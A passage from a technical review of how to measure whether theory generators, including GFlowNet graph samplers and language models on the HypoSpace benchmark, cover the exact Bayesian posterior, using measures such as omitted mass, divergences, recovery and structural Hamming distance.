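The most direct measure is the total exact posterior of the theories that the generator can propose, or one minus the omitted share $m$. Here it is 8/9, and $m$ is 1/9. A neural network rarely gives a theory a probability of exactly zero, so in practice it makes more sense to ask how much of the posterior the generator reaches in $N$ independent draws. On average this is

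$$\sum_{\tau}P(\tau)\left(1-(1-Q(\tau))^N\right)$$

With four draws, the generator covers 0.74 of the posterior mass on average, and a perfect posterior sampler covers 0.75. With twenty draws, they cover 0.88 and 0.98. The omission can therefore be almost undetectable in a test with few draws.

Mass reached describes the posterior at one moment, and it can change a great deal with new data. The observation $f(1,0)=1$ rules out y and x AND y. The exact posterior is then 7/9 for x and 2/9 for x OR y, so the omitted share has doubled. A scorer that still relies on the original proposals has only x left, so it predicts with certainty that $f(0,1)$ will be 0, although the exact probability that it will be 1 is 2/9. If the output is 1, only x OR y fits the data, and the omitted share rises to 1.

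In general, new data $D'$ multiply the omitted share by the ratio between how well the omitted theories predicted those data and how well the whole language did:

$$m'=m\,\frac{P(D'\mid\text{omitted theories})}{P(D')}$$

In the example, x OR y predicted both outputs with certainty, while the exact posterior over the whole language had given them a probability of 1/9, so the share of x OR y grew ninefold. If the language contains the true theory, the omitted share is therefore also the probability that the true theory is missing.

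The scorer in this example would detect the problem, because none of its theories fits the data any more. But if the theories allowed for noise, some would keep a small likelihood, and renormalising those likelihoods would produce a confident posterior. Rerunning the generator on all three observations might solve the problem, so a test should rerun it only if the real system would.

### Total variation and the two directions of divergence

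The total variation distance, $\frac12\sum_\tau|P(\tau)-Q(\tau)|$, is the most that $Q$'s probability can differ from $P$'s on any yes-or-no question about which theory is true. In the Boolean example, the difference is largest on the question of whether the function ignores one of its inputs, as the functions x and y both do. The exact probability is 0.778 and the generator's is 0.9, a difference of 0.122.

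The total variation distance is never smaller than the omitted share, but it does not distinguish an omission from a wrong weight. A generator with probabilities of 0.511, 0.267, 0.111 and 0.111 has the same distance of 0.122, even though it proposes all four functions. A scorer that computes its own priors and likelihoods could fully correct these weights, but it could not add a function that the generator omitted.

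The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two distributions. It has two directions, which differ in the distribution that supplies the weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_\tau Q(\tau)\ln\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}$$

In $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, a theory that the generator omits has a weight of zero and adds nothing to the sum. The omission increases the divergence only because the other theories then have too much probability. If a generator omits a share $m$ of the posterior and keeps the remaining theories in the correct proportions, its total variation distance is $m$ and its $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ is $-\ln(1-m)$. This divergence is 0.105 nats when the generator omits a tenth of the posterior and 0.693 nats when it omits half.

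Nikzad and colleagues give guarantees of this kind for a graph sampler that discards low-scoring parent sets to save time. For a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$, the total variation distance stays within $\varepsilon$ and the KL divergence within $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. These bounds are reasonable for approximating the current posterior when $\varepsilon$ is small. But a tolerance of 1/9 would allow the loss of x OR y, the only function still consistent with the data after the next two observations.

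In the second direction, any omission makes the divergence infinite, whether the missing theory has a posterior of 1/9 or one in a billion. Researchers often avoid this by adding a small constant to every probability. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026) adds $10^{-9}$ when it compares how often each token appears at each position in a sequence. In the Boolean example, adding $10^{-9}$ changes the infinite value to about 2.0 nats, while adding $10^{-6}$ changes it to 1.2, so the result depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. The paper also reports how many of the listed correct answers the sampler found, which is easier to interpret.

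By contrast, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ would be infinite if the generator proposed an invalid theory such as NOT x even once in a thousand draws, because NOT x has a posterior of zero. This direction of the divergence is therefore a poor summary for language models, which often give some invalid answers.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, $A=\frac12(P+Q)$:

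$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,A)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,A)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. Whitammer and colleagues use it for GFlowNets so as not to favour either direction of KL. However, it makes omissions less noticeable, because a theory that the generator never proposes adds only half its posterior times $\ln 2$. For x OR y this is 0.039, which is most of the total of 0.042, but that total is only 6% of the maximum.

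### Recovery after a fixed number of draws

Recovery is the fraction of the admissible set that a generator finds in a given number of proposals. Suppose the set contains $M$ theories and the generator makes $N$ independent draws. It finds theory $\tau$ at least once with probability $1-(1-Q(\tau))^N$, which is one minus the chance of missing it every time. The expected number of theories found is the sum of these probabilities, and Chen and colleagues divide it by $M$ to get the expected recovery:

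$$\mathbb{E}[\text{recovery}]=\frac1M\sum_{\tau}\left(1-(1-Q(\tau))^N\right)$$

For the Boolean generator, this gives 0.54 after four draws. More draws raise it toward 0.75 but never past it, because the generator gives one function probability zero.

The formula also limits how well any generator can do with independent draws. Extra probability raises the chance of finding a theory by less and less as that theory becomes more likely. Moving probability from a likelier theory to a less likely one therefore raises the expected recovery, and the best possible generator is uniform over the admissible set. If it makes as many draws as there are theories, its expected recovery is

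$$1-\left(1-\frac1M\right)^M\approx1-\frac1e\approx0.63$$

If a uniform generator makes $M$ independent draws from a language of $M$ theories, the expected fraction it finds is 0.68 when $M = 4$ and 0.63 when $M = 160$. It would need about $3M$ draws to find 95% of the theories on average, and an average of about 905 draws to find all 160.

Chen and colleagues usually allow exactly $M$ proposals, so a generator that draws independently and has no preference for any theory could score 63%. But their prompts include the model's earlier proposals, so the draws are not independent, and several models score well above 63%. A small budget also limits the score, since ten draws can recover at most 6% of 160 theories, even with no repeats. *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance* corrects for this in one of its measures by dividing the number of answers found by the smaller of $N$ and $M$.

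Most generators are far from uniform. Suppose a "head" of $K$ favourite theories has a total probability $\alpha$, and the remaining theories form the tail. The generator can find at most $K$ theories in the head. The chance of finding any one theory is at most $N$ times its probability, so the expected number from the tail is at most $N(1-\alpha)$. Together these give the bound that Chen and colleagues use to explain why recovery can stay low:

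$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number found}]\le K+N(1-\alpha)$$

If ten of 160 theories have 99% of the probability, then 160 draws include at most 11.6 distinct theories on average, or about 7% of the total, even if every draw is valid. A thousand draws include at most 20 on average.

Low recovery is not always a fault, however. If those ten theories also had 99% of the exact posterior, a perfect posterior sampler would have the same low recovery. In the Boolean example, such a sampler has an expected recovery of 0.62 after four draws, while a uniform generator has 0.68 even though it does not match the posterior. Recovery gives every admissible theory equal weight, so it agrees with posterior mass only when the theories are equally probable, as with noise-free data and a flat prior. With any other prior, recovery still shows how many alternatives would be available if new data ruled out the theories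 that are now most probable.

### When every edge is right and every graph is wrong

Researchers often summarise a distribution over causal graphs by its edge marginals, the total probability of each arrow. But the marginals do not show which arrows occur together.

Suppose two arrows, A and B, can appear in the same graph without forming a loop. The exact posterior gives probability 1/2 to the graph with A alone and 1/2 to the graph with B alone. A generator proposes the graph with both arrows half the time and the empty graph the other half. Each arrow has probability 1/2 under both distributions, so the marginals agree. But the generator never proposes a graph with nonzero posterior probability, so the mass reached is 0, the total variation distance is 1, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum.

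Boolean functions have a similar problem. Their nearest equivalent to an edge marginal is the probability that the output is 1 for a given input. For $f(1,0)$, the exact probability is $7/18+1/9=0.5$. The generator also gives 0.5, although it never proposes x OR y, because it gives x enough extra probability to make up the difference. For $f(0,1)$, the exact probability is 0.5 and the generator's is 0.4. The probability that both outputs are 1 is 1/9 under the exact posterior and 0 under the generator.

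A less extreme version of the graph example occurs in real systems. Dhir, Ashman and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery*, tested three neural networks that take a data set and output a distribution over graphs. They generated data in which one of two variables causes the other, then rescaled both variables to remove all information about the direction, so the exact posterior probability of each direction is 1/2. They drew 500 graphs from each network for each of 100 data sets.

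One of the networks, AVICI, predicts each arrow separately. Its two edge marginals were 0.45 and 0.42, fairly close to the correct value of 0.5. But 32% of its graphs had no arrow and 19% had arrows both ways, which is a loop. The 19% is almost exactly what two independent arrows would give ($0.45\times0.42$). AVICI's total variation distance from the exact posterior works out at 0.51. The network that Dhir and colleagues propose, BCNP, first samples an ordering of the variables and then the arrows that fit it, so it cannot produce loops. Its distance from the exact posterior was about 0.01.

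AUROC, a standard score based on edge marginals, is the probability that a randomly chosen true arrow has a higher marginal than a randomly chosen absent one. It barely separated AVICI from BCNP on graphs with 20 variables. On dense graphs with linear relationships, AVICI scored 0.83 and BCNP 0.85. This shows how little AUROC reveals about a fault that was obvious with two variables, although we can't tell from these scores how far either network was from the exact posterior at 20 variables.

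### Comparing with the true graph instead of the posterior

AUROC's second limitation, which it shares with most of the usual scores for causal graphs, is that it compares the generator with the single graph that produced the simulated data, not with the posterior. Another common score is the expected structural Hamming distance (SHD). The SHD between two graphs is the number of arrows to add, remove or reverse to turn one into the other. The expected SHD is the average SHD between the generator's graphs and the true graph, and lower values are better.

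A generator can improve this score by collapsing onto a single graph. In the rain example, with the uniform prior, suppose the true graph is a random draw from the exact posterior. The average scores are then:

- 1.96 for a generator that samples from the exact posterior
- 1.89 for one that always proposes the empty graph
- 1.76 for one that always proposes the graph whose only arrow is R → W

The generator that always proposes R → W covers only 6.6% of the posterior but gets the best expected SHD. Expected SHD is an average over the proposed graphs, so no mixture of graphs can beat the best single one. Deleu criticises the metric on similar grounds, arguing that it tends to favour sparse graphs and that the goal of a Bayesian method is to approximate the posterior rather than recover the true graph.

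*Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery* (Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters in practice. It used graphs with five variables, small enough to compute the exact posterior by listing every DAG. Each variable was a weighted sum of its parents plus Gaussian noise. In one version, all variables had the same noise variance, which makes the true graph identifiable with enough data. In the other, the variances differed, so Markov equivalent graphs remained indistinguishable. The researchers generated 20 data sets for each setting, with 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations per data set, and ran each method from three random starting points on each.

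One study scored several approximate methods, and the exact posterior itself, on eight standard metrics. Four compare graphs: expected structural Hamming distance (SHD), the same distance between equivalence classes, AUROC, and a related score based on precision and recall. The other four measure how well the sampled models predict new data, with or without interventions. With only five observations, the exact posterior scored worse on these metrics than some of the approximate methods, so a researcher using them to choose a method could have rejected one that reproduces the posterior exactly.

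The study then ranked the methods by their distance from the exact posterior over graphs and compared this ranking with those from the standard metrics. With five observations, the graph metrics had little or no correlation with that distance when the true graph was not identifiable, and only slightly more when it was. With ten observations, they were still a poor guide to it. With 100, the rankings began to agree, much more so when the true graph was identifiable.

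Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues explain this by the posterior's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads over graphs. With plenty of data and an identifiable model, the true graph has nearly all the posterior probability, so comparing a generator with that graph is almost the same as comparing it with the posterior. The two comparisons differ when there are few data or several equivalent graphs, which is also when a list of alternatives is most useful.

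The result is somewhat harder to interpret because DiBS, one of the approximate methods, had a prior designed to match the way the researchers generated the graphs. Such a prior can legitimately improve predictions when data are scarce, so scoring better than the exact posterior need not always indicate a flaw in the metric. On one family of graphs, though, this prior dominated so much that DiBS proposed a graph with no arrows when it had few data. The rain example also shows that a collapsed generator can score better than the exact posterior even if the prior is correct.

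The measure of distance from the exact posterior is a maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of graphs within each distribution with the average similarity between the two. It needs only samples, but the result depends on how similarity is defined. If similarity is the number of arrows on which two graphs agree, the measure depends only on the edge marginals, and it is zero in the example with arrows A and B. If similarity instead falls exponentially with the number of differences, the measure is positive in that example. When both distributions are available as full tables, total variation avoids the need to define similarity.

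For problems too large for an exact posterior, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest testing the generator on a practical task, such as estimating the effect of an intervention or choosing the next experiment. Deleu also considers such tasks probably the most reliable evaluation. They measure errors that matter to the user, but a good result applies only to the questions in the task.

Practice has changed only partly since then. *SVI-DAG* (2026) still evaluates its approximate posteriors against the true graph, using four scores, including expected SHD, AUROC and the Brier score. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each arrow's probability and its true value, which is 1 if the arrow is present and 0 if it is absent. If the data cannot distinguish R → W from W → R, an exact posterior gives each of them 0.5 and so cannot score zero. The paper confuses calibration with certainty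 when it describes a perfectly calibrated posterior as one that scores zero by giving probability 1 to every true arrow and 0 to every other.

*Joint Causal Structure and Cluster Discovery Using Variational Inference* (2026) measures the distance to the exact posterior on problems small enough to list, and uses expected SHD and AUROC on larger ones. Its graphs connect clusters of variables rather than single variables, so there are fewer graphs to list. With four clusters, it can list them all for up to seven variables.

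Exact posteriors can also separate a generator's errors from those of the theory language. *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?* (2026) lists every DAG to study what happens when an unrecorded variable influences two recorded ones. Because the posterior is exact, any false arrow it supports must come from the missing variable rather than a poor approximation.

### Substitutes based on rewards and samples

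Researchers often evaluate GFlowNets only by the rewards of the sampled objects, meaning their unnormalised posterior weights. One such score, called "accuracy", divides the average reward of the generator's samples by the average reward under the exact posterior and caps the result at 100%. In the Boolean example, the rewards are 7/8 for x and y and 1/4 for the other two functions, and the posterior average is 0.736. A generator that proposes only x averages 0.875, so it scores 100%.

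da Silva and colleagues found the same problem in trained samplers. They tested two GFlowNet variants without a constraint that is necessary for sampling in proportion to reward. Both variants scored 100% on this measure when generating sets and bags (sets that allow repeats), while a standard GFlowNet, which learned the right distribution, scored 94% and 81%. The faulty samplers also looked better by the number of high-reward objects found during training and by the average reward of the best ones.

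*Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) uses a stricter test, which compares the generator's whole distribution of rewards with the target's on problems small enough to enumerate. This would catch a generator that proposed only x. A generator that proposed x with probability 7/9 and x AND y with probability 2/9 would still pass, even though it missed half the posterior, because x and y have the same reward, as do x AND y and x OR y. The paper notes that its method compares only rewards.

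If the generator's probabilities are available but there are too many theories to sum over, a test can compare the generator with the posterior on small groups of theories. da Silva and colleagues take random subsets of the objects, renormalise both distributions within each subset, and average the total variation distances. On sets and sequences, this average ranked samplers in almost the same order as the full distance, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90, and took up to a thousand times less computation.

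A theory that is never in a subset cannot affect the score. In the rain and wet pavement example, the badly trained generator almost never proposes W → R, but it gives the other two graphs the correct relative probabilities. If the subsets came from its own samples, its score would be close to zero, even though the full distance is 0.39. The subsets should therefore come from a source that can produce every theory, such as a uniform sampler or the exact posterior.

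When a generator's probabilities can only be estimated from sample counts, even a perfect generator will appear to be wrong. If the exact posterior were uniform over the 29,281 DAGs on five variables, the frequencies in a thousand samples from a perfect generator would have a total variation distance of at least 0.966 from that posterior.

One remedy is to measure how large this error would be for a perfect generator. *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) does this for a GFlowNet that samples masks, which switch off parts of a neural network. It compares the GFlowNet with the exact distribution, then repeats the comparison with 100,000 fresh samples from the exact distribution in place of the GFlowNet. The GFlowNet's average Jensen–Shannon divergence fell within the 95% range for exact samples in only 17% of cases, so most of the differences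 were more than sampling noise, even though the two distributions looked almost identical in plots.

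## Trained graph samplers against the exact posterior

### Five variables, 29,281 graphs

Deleu and colleagues compared DAG-GFlowNet with the exact posterior on five variables, where a computer can easily score all 29,281 DAGs. For each of 20 tests, they drew a random graph, gave every arrow a random strength and generated 100 records with a little Gaussian noise. The sampler was given only the records. They computed the exact posterior from the BGe score of every graph, with a uniform prior.

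The sampler's probabilities correlated strongly with the exact ones for three features of the graph: an arrow from one variable to another, a directed path from one variable to another, and one variable's membership in another's Markov blanket. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once the values in the blanket are known, the rest of the graph gives no more information about the variable.

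This agreement is encouraging, but it leaves most of the posterior untested. Five variables have 20 possible arrows, 20 possible paths and 10 possible blanket pairs, so the comparison involves at most 50 numbers per data set, while the posterior has 29,280 independent probabilities. Very different distributions over graphs can therefore share all 50 numbers, just as matching edge marginals can hide a complete mismatch between graphs. A high correlation also shows only that the points lie near a straight line, not necessarily the line of equality.

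### Five ways to train the same sampler

Whitammer and colleagues made the more demanding comparison by computing the sampler's probability for every graph and measuring the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that distribution and the exact posterior. The divergence is 0 for a perfect match and 0.693 for no overlap. They again used 100 records per data set so that the posterior would have many separate peaks.

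The experiment compared three training objectives: modified detailed balance (DAG-GFlowNet's local condition), trajectory balance and reverse KL. Reverse KL minimises $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, where $Q$ and $P$ are now distributions over construction paths. Training is on-policy if the sampler learns only from paths it generates itself, and off-policy if the paths come from another source, such as a version of the sampler that sometimes acts at random.

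| Objective | 3 variables | 4 variables | 5 variables | Equivalent missing share, 5 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified detailed balance, off-policy | 0.000005 | 0.00002 | 0.0005 | 0.1% |
| Trajectory balance, off-policy | 0.0000004 | 0.000009 | 0.0005 | 0.2% |
| Trajectory balance, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.123 | 0.277 | 60% |
| Reverse KL, on-policy | 0.022 | 0.125 | 0.306 | 65% |
| Reverse KL, off-policy | 0.014 | 0.605 | 0.656 | 99% |

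The last column translates the five-variable distances into omissions. If a sampler leaves out a share $m$ of the posterior and keeps the other graphs in the correct proportions, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\ln 2+\tfrac12(1-m)\ln(1-m)-\tfrac12(2-m)\ln(2-m)$$

The column gives the $m$ that would produce the measured distance. The real errors are probably a mixture of omissions and wrong weights, so for the three poor samplers this is only a rough guide to scale. For the two good ones it is also an upper limit on how much they omitted, because an omitted graph adds half its posterior times $\ln 2$ to the divergence and no graph can reduce it. On average, these two samplers omitted at most 0.2% of the posterior.

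This is much stronger evidence for DAG-GFlowNet's approach than the correlations, although the sampler was not quite the same. Deleu notes that a graph neural network had by then replaced the original linear Transformer (a neural network whose computation grows in proportion to the size of its input).

The table also shows that a very small test can mislead. Off-policy reverse KL did better than either on-policy method on three variables but was the worst of all on five. From four variables to five, even the good samplers' distances grew quickly, by a factor of about 23 for modified detailed balance and 58 for trajectory balance. At the same rates, the distance would be between 0.01 and 0.03 on six variables and at least 0.24 on seven. This extrapolation is crude, and longer training might slow the growth, but a test on six variables would still be feasible and informative.

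### Why exploration decides which graphs are missed

The two on-policy rows are similar for a mathematical reason. Let $\ell$ be the squared log ratio that trajectory balance penalises on a path. Whitammer and colleagues prove that

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\nabla \ell]$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the sampler's parameters. On-policy trajectory balance therefore pushes the sampler in the same average direction as reverse KL. Both objectives weight each path by how often the sampler already takes it, so a graph that the sampler almost never builds has almost no influence on training.

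Exploration can greatly change the average loss. The badly trained generator for rain (R) and wet pavement (W) adds W → R only once in a million runs, so its average on-policy loss is 0.0002, which is almost perfect. If the first action in 10% of runs is a random choice between stopping and the two possible arrows, W → R comes up in about one run in 30, and the average loss rises to about 6, which is terrible. The sampler still has the same fault, but training can now begin to correct it.

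Trajectory balance can use these extra paths directly because its condition should hold on every path, however it was generated. Reverse KL is defined as an average over the sampler's own paths, so to train it on other paths, Whitammer and colleagues use importance weighting. They multiply each path's contribution by its probability under the sampler divided by its probability under the exploratory version. For W → R the weight is about 0.00003, which almost exactly cancels the extra sampling that exploration gave that graph. On average, the sampler receives the same correction as it would on-policy, but the uneven weights add noise. That helps explain the last row of the table, where exploration made reverse KL worse.

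Whitammer and colleagues saw a related pattern on a 128 by 128 grid with a region of high probability near each corner. A sampler starts in one corner and must cross a large area of low probability to reach the other regions. Samplers trained on reverse KL can reach a low loss without finding all four. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$, heavily penalises missed regions, and samplers trained on it found all four sooner but reproduced them imprecisely. Samplers trained with trajectory balance found all four and reproduced them accurately, and did so much faster with exploration.

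These results don't rule out divergences as training objectives. da Silva, da Silva and Mesquita (2024), in *On Divergence Measures for Training GFlowNets*, argue that the poor results for KL may come from biased and noisy gradient estimates. They add correction terms that reduce the noise without adding bias, and report that training with a divergence then often converges faster than training with the usual losses. They also study families of divergences with a parameter $\alpha$ that controls how much the sampler favours covering all the peaks over concentrating on one. Early in training on a mixture of bell curves, $\alpha=-2$ covered all the peaks but blurred them together, $\alpha=2$ concentrated on a single peak, and $\alpha=0.5$ gave an accurate approximation.

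Their argument is a good reason not to treat the last row of the table as evidence against reverse KL itself. The on-policy rows are harder to explain by noise, because trajectory balance reduces noise through its learned $Z$ and did about as badly. Reducing noise also would not make W → R appear more often than once in a million runs.

DAG-GFlowNet starts by choosing all its actions at random. The share of random actions then falls gradually to a minimum above zero, so the sampler never relies entirely on its learned policy. It also stores past steps and trains on random batches of them, which lets it keep learning from a rare graph long after building it.

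### Samplers that never stop adding arrows

Deleu found that DAG-GFlowNet's stop probabilities can shrink together until the sampler outputs only graphs with an edge between every pair of variables. Five variables have 120 such graphs, one for each ordering, so the sampler would miss more than 99.5% of the theories in the language.

Only the steps that end in a fully joined graph guard against this fault during training. On three variables, 18 of the 48 steps that add an arrow end in such a graph, so they come up often in training. On five variables, only 1,200 of 176,320 steps do (0.7%), and on six, about 0.03%. The safeguard works best on the smallest problems, so a three-variable test could easily miss the fault.

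### Posteriors with sharp peaks

A large data set causes a different problem, because it can make some graphs far more probable than others. Suppose the pattern in the rain example continues for 40 days, with rain on half of them and wet pavement on exactly the rainy days. The graph R → W is 1.8 times as probable as the graph with no arrows after four days, and about 390 million times as probable after 40. The balance condition requires the network's step probabilities to match that ratio, and in a larger graph the required ratios range from huge to tiny depending on the arrow. Deleu and colleagues found that this wide range made training harder as the data set grew.

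Rescaling large inputs, the usual remedy in machine learning, would change the posterior here. Dividing the log ratios by ten would turn a ratio of 390 million into about 7. With two variables, the graph with no arrows would then get a probability of 6.5% instead of about one in a billion. A sampler could learn this flattened posterior perfectly and still be badly wrong about the real one.

Deleu suggests starting with a flattened posterior and gradually sharpening it during training, or starting from a sampler trained on part of the data. Scaling the network's outputs with the size of the data set worked in some cases but made training less stable. The exact comparisons on five variables all used 100 records, so they don't show how well any of these methods work with thousands.

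### How many samples training needs

Yu (2025), in *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior*, derives bounds on the number of training paths that a GFlowNet needs. To bring the total variation distance below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, the required number is at most of the order of

$$N\sim\frac{|S|\,L\,\ln(|S|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and $L$ is the length of the longest path. For DAG-GFlowNet, every DAG is a state and the longest path adds all the arrows that fit. Going from five variables to six therefore multiplies the bound by roughly 260, nearly all of it from the larger number of graphs.

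The formula gives a worst-case bound. It does not account for a neural network's ability to generalise from graphs it has seen to similar ones, which is the main reason to use a network. It also assumes that at every stage of training, each state appears with probability at least some constant divided by $|S|$. A sampler that almost never visits part of the language violates that assumption, so the bound does not cover the omissions that matter most here.

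A second result in the paper deals with them more directly. In it, the number of samples is proportional to the largest ratio, over all paths, of a path's target probability to its probability during training. For the faulty rain generator, this ratio is about 390,000 on-policy and about 12 with the 10% exploration described earlier. Yu also bounds how errors in single steps build up, and that bound grows exponentially with path length. This is another reason to be cautious about dense graphs on many variables, which take many steps to build.

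### Samplers of 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved exploration, but exact checks are still limited to small or artificial targets. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (2025) measured exact distances for sets and sequences. *Learning a Mixture of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and Lahlou, 2026) still describes GFlowNets as often failing on simple distributions with several peaks, even when there are relatively few objects.

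Their clearest example is a line of 256 positions. The sampler starts at position 1 and at each step either stops or moves one place to the right. The target distribution has one peak at position 3 and another at 254. To reach the second peak, the sampler has to move 253 times without stopping. If it had a one-half chance of stopping at each step, as an untrained network might, its chance of getting there would be less than one in $10^{76}$.

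The proposed solution divides the line into three parts and trains a component of the sampler for each. Training is certain to visit every part, since the component for the last third, for example, can't stop before it gets there. A component could still miss a peak inside its own part. The components share one network, and the system learns how much of the total probability belongs to each part. An ordinary GFlowNet needed more than three times as many training steps to get about as close to the known target, measured by total variation distance.

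The same paper divides graphs by their number of edges. It uses ancestral graphs, which can represent unrecorded common causes. Researchers can compare whole distributions only for tiny graphs of this kind, so they also trained the sampler on an artificial target, a standard random-graph model whose edge marginals they could compute with Robinson's formula. The mixture explored more and learned faster. But matching the edge marginals doesn't show that the graphs themselves are right, and such a target may lack the isolated peaks of a posterior from real data.

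*SVI-DAG* addresses the problem of samplers missing peaks without using a GFlowNet. It samples an ordering of the variables, which rules out loops, and uses a neural network to make the arrows depend on each other. Training tends to settle on a few peaks, so it also trains a set of orderings that repel each other. The paper cites Scientist AI as a reason for tracking uncertainty over causal theories, and it reports results competitive with five other Bayesian methods. But its scores compare the sampled graphs with the true one, so they can't show how much of the posterior the repulsion recovers. Enumerating the posterior on five variables and comparing it with samples drawn with and without the repulsion would measure this directly.

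### When there are too many graphs to list

Deleu and colleagues compared DAG-GFlowNet with six other methods only on larger problems. MC³ and Gadget are Markov chain samplers, two bootstrap methods learn one graph from each of many resampled data sets, and DiBS and BCD Nets fit an approximate posterior by optimisation. One of the problems was a standard data set with measurements of 11 proteins in 853 human immune cells. The reference for that problem was a graph with 17 arrows that biologists had inferred, which may be incomplete.

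| Method | Average number of arrows | Expected SHD (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC³ | 10.96 | 22.66 | 0.508 |
| Gadget | 10.59 | 21.77 | 0.479 |
| Bootstrap GES | 11.11 | 23.07 | 0.548 |
| Bootstrap PC | 7.83 | 20.65 | 0.520 |
| DiBS | 12.62 | 23.32 | 0.518 |
| BCD Nets | 4.14 | 18.14 | 0.510 |
| DAG-GFlowNet | 11.25 | 22.88 | 0.541 |

BCD Nets had the lowest expected SHD of the methods, but a program that always proposed the empty graph would have had a still lower one, 17. The 1,000 BCD Nets samples contained only two different graphs. Both had a log score about 134 below that of the best equivalence class found by a greedy search, so each was roughly $10^{58}$ times less probable than a graph in that class. The AUROC values are all close to 0.5, the value for random guessing.

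The scores of the sampled graphs are more informative, because the ratio between two graphs' posteriors doesn't depend on the evidence. DiBS produced many graphs with very low scores, and 1.5% of its samples contained a loop. DAG-GFlowNet, like the Markov chain methods, sampled several equivalence classes and several members of the same class. Its best class scored higher than Gadget's but lower than MC³'s, which suggests it may have missed some of the most probable graphs.

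A second test on the same proteins used 5,400 records from nine experimental conditions, six of them interventions. The exact reference was limited to edge marginals, which Eaton and Murphy had earlier computed for these data by dynamic programming. Those marginals had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.700 for DAG-GFlowNet and 0.665 for MC³. Some of the gap between the exact result and the samplers may come from a difference in priors, because the exact result dates from 2007, before Tian and He published their method for a uniform prior.

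On 20 variables, Deleu and colleagues found DAG-GFlowNet competitive with other methods by expected SHD and AUROC. Across 1,000 graphs it sampled, its log probabilities rose with the log rewards at close to the correct rate, though this check can't detect graphs that the sampler never proposes. On 50 variables, it was still competitive but its results varied more, and Deleu and colleagues suspected that the network wasn't fitting the balance conditions closely enough.

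The protein problem has too many DAGs to list, but a trained sampler can still be checked against its exact posterior. Tian and He's recurrence sums over every DAG on 11 variables in about 177,000 basic steps, and exact samplers can draw graphs from that posterior. The probability that DAG-GFlowNet produces a given graph is also easy to compute exactly for a graph with 11 arrows, about the average in its samples from the 853 cells, because it depends on 2,048 smaller graphs. Researchers could therefore draw a few hundred graphs from the exact posterior and see which ones DAG-GFlowNet almost never produces. On 20 variables the sum is still feasible, but DAG-GFlowNet's probabilities for dense graphs would have to be estimated. At 50 variables, no general method can compute the exact posterior.

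## Language models against complete lists of admissible hypotheses

A language model can propose theories in any theory language that a prompt can describe, including languages small enough for a program to list every theory. HypoSpace, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026), gives a model some observations and uses such a list to test how many of the matching theories the model can find.

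### Three tasks with complete lists

In the causal task, an experimenter disturbs one variable at a time and records which others change. A graph is valid if the variables that changed are exactly the disturbed variable's descendants, those it reaches by following arrows. Suppose disturbing A changes both B and C. Five graphs on three variables fit: the fork B ← A → C, the chains A → B → C and A → C → B, and the two graphs that start from A and connect every pair of variables. If disturbing B then changes C, only two graphs remain, the chain A → B → C with and without a direct arrow from A to C. Two proposals count as the same graph only if they have the same arrows.

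The second task gives the model the top view of stacked blocks and asks for a three-dimensional arrangement that reproduces the view and has no floating blocks. In Chen and colleagues' software, the difficulty depends on how many squares of a 3 by 3 grid are occupied. Each occupied square can hold a column of one, two or three blocks, so three occupied squares allow 27 arrangements.

The third task is about inheritance. The inputs x and y indicate whether each parent has a trait, and the output indicates whether the offspring has it. The model proposes a Boolean expression, which is valid if it reproduces every observed output. The program treats x AND y and y AND x as one hypothesis, reduces x AND x to x, and ignores brackets in a chain of identical operators. It makes no other simplifications. These rules would reduce the 14 expressions in the earlier Boolean example to eight hypotheses,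 one for each of the six functions plus NOT NOT x and NOT NOT y.

Besides recovery, Chen and colleagues report validity, the share of proposals that fit the observations, and uniqueness, the share that differ from all earlier proposals. Uniqueness means little by itself, because a new wrong answer also counts as unique. On causal graphs with five variables, Llama 3.3 70B scored 86% for uniqueness and 18% for validity.

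The data here have no noise, so recovery matches posterior mass under a uniform prior over the listed forms. If each extra arrow halved a graph's prior, the chain A → B → C would have a posterior of 2/3 and the version with the direct arrow A → C would have 1/3, but both would still count equally toward recovery.

### High recovery on small sets

The main results are for seven models, the newest of them from August 2025. The table gives average recovery in percent.

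| Model | Causal, 4 variables | Causal, 6 variables | Blocks, 27 arrangements | Boolean, basic operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 99.2 | 95.1 | 100 |
| Grok-4 | 100 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 89.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.2 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 82.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 77.5 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 69.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.9 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.0 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 29.0 |

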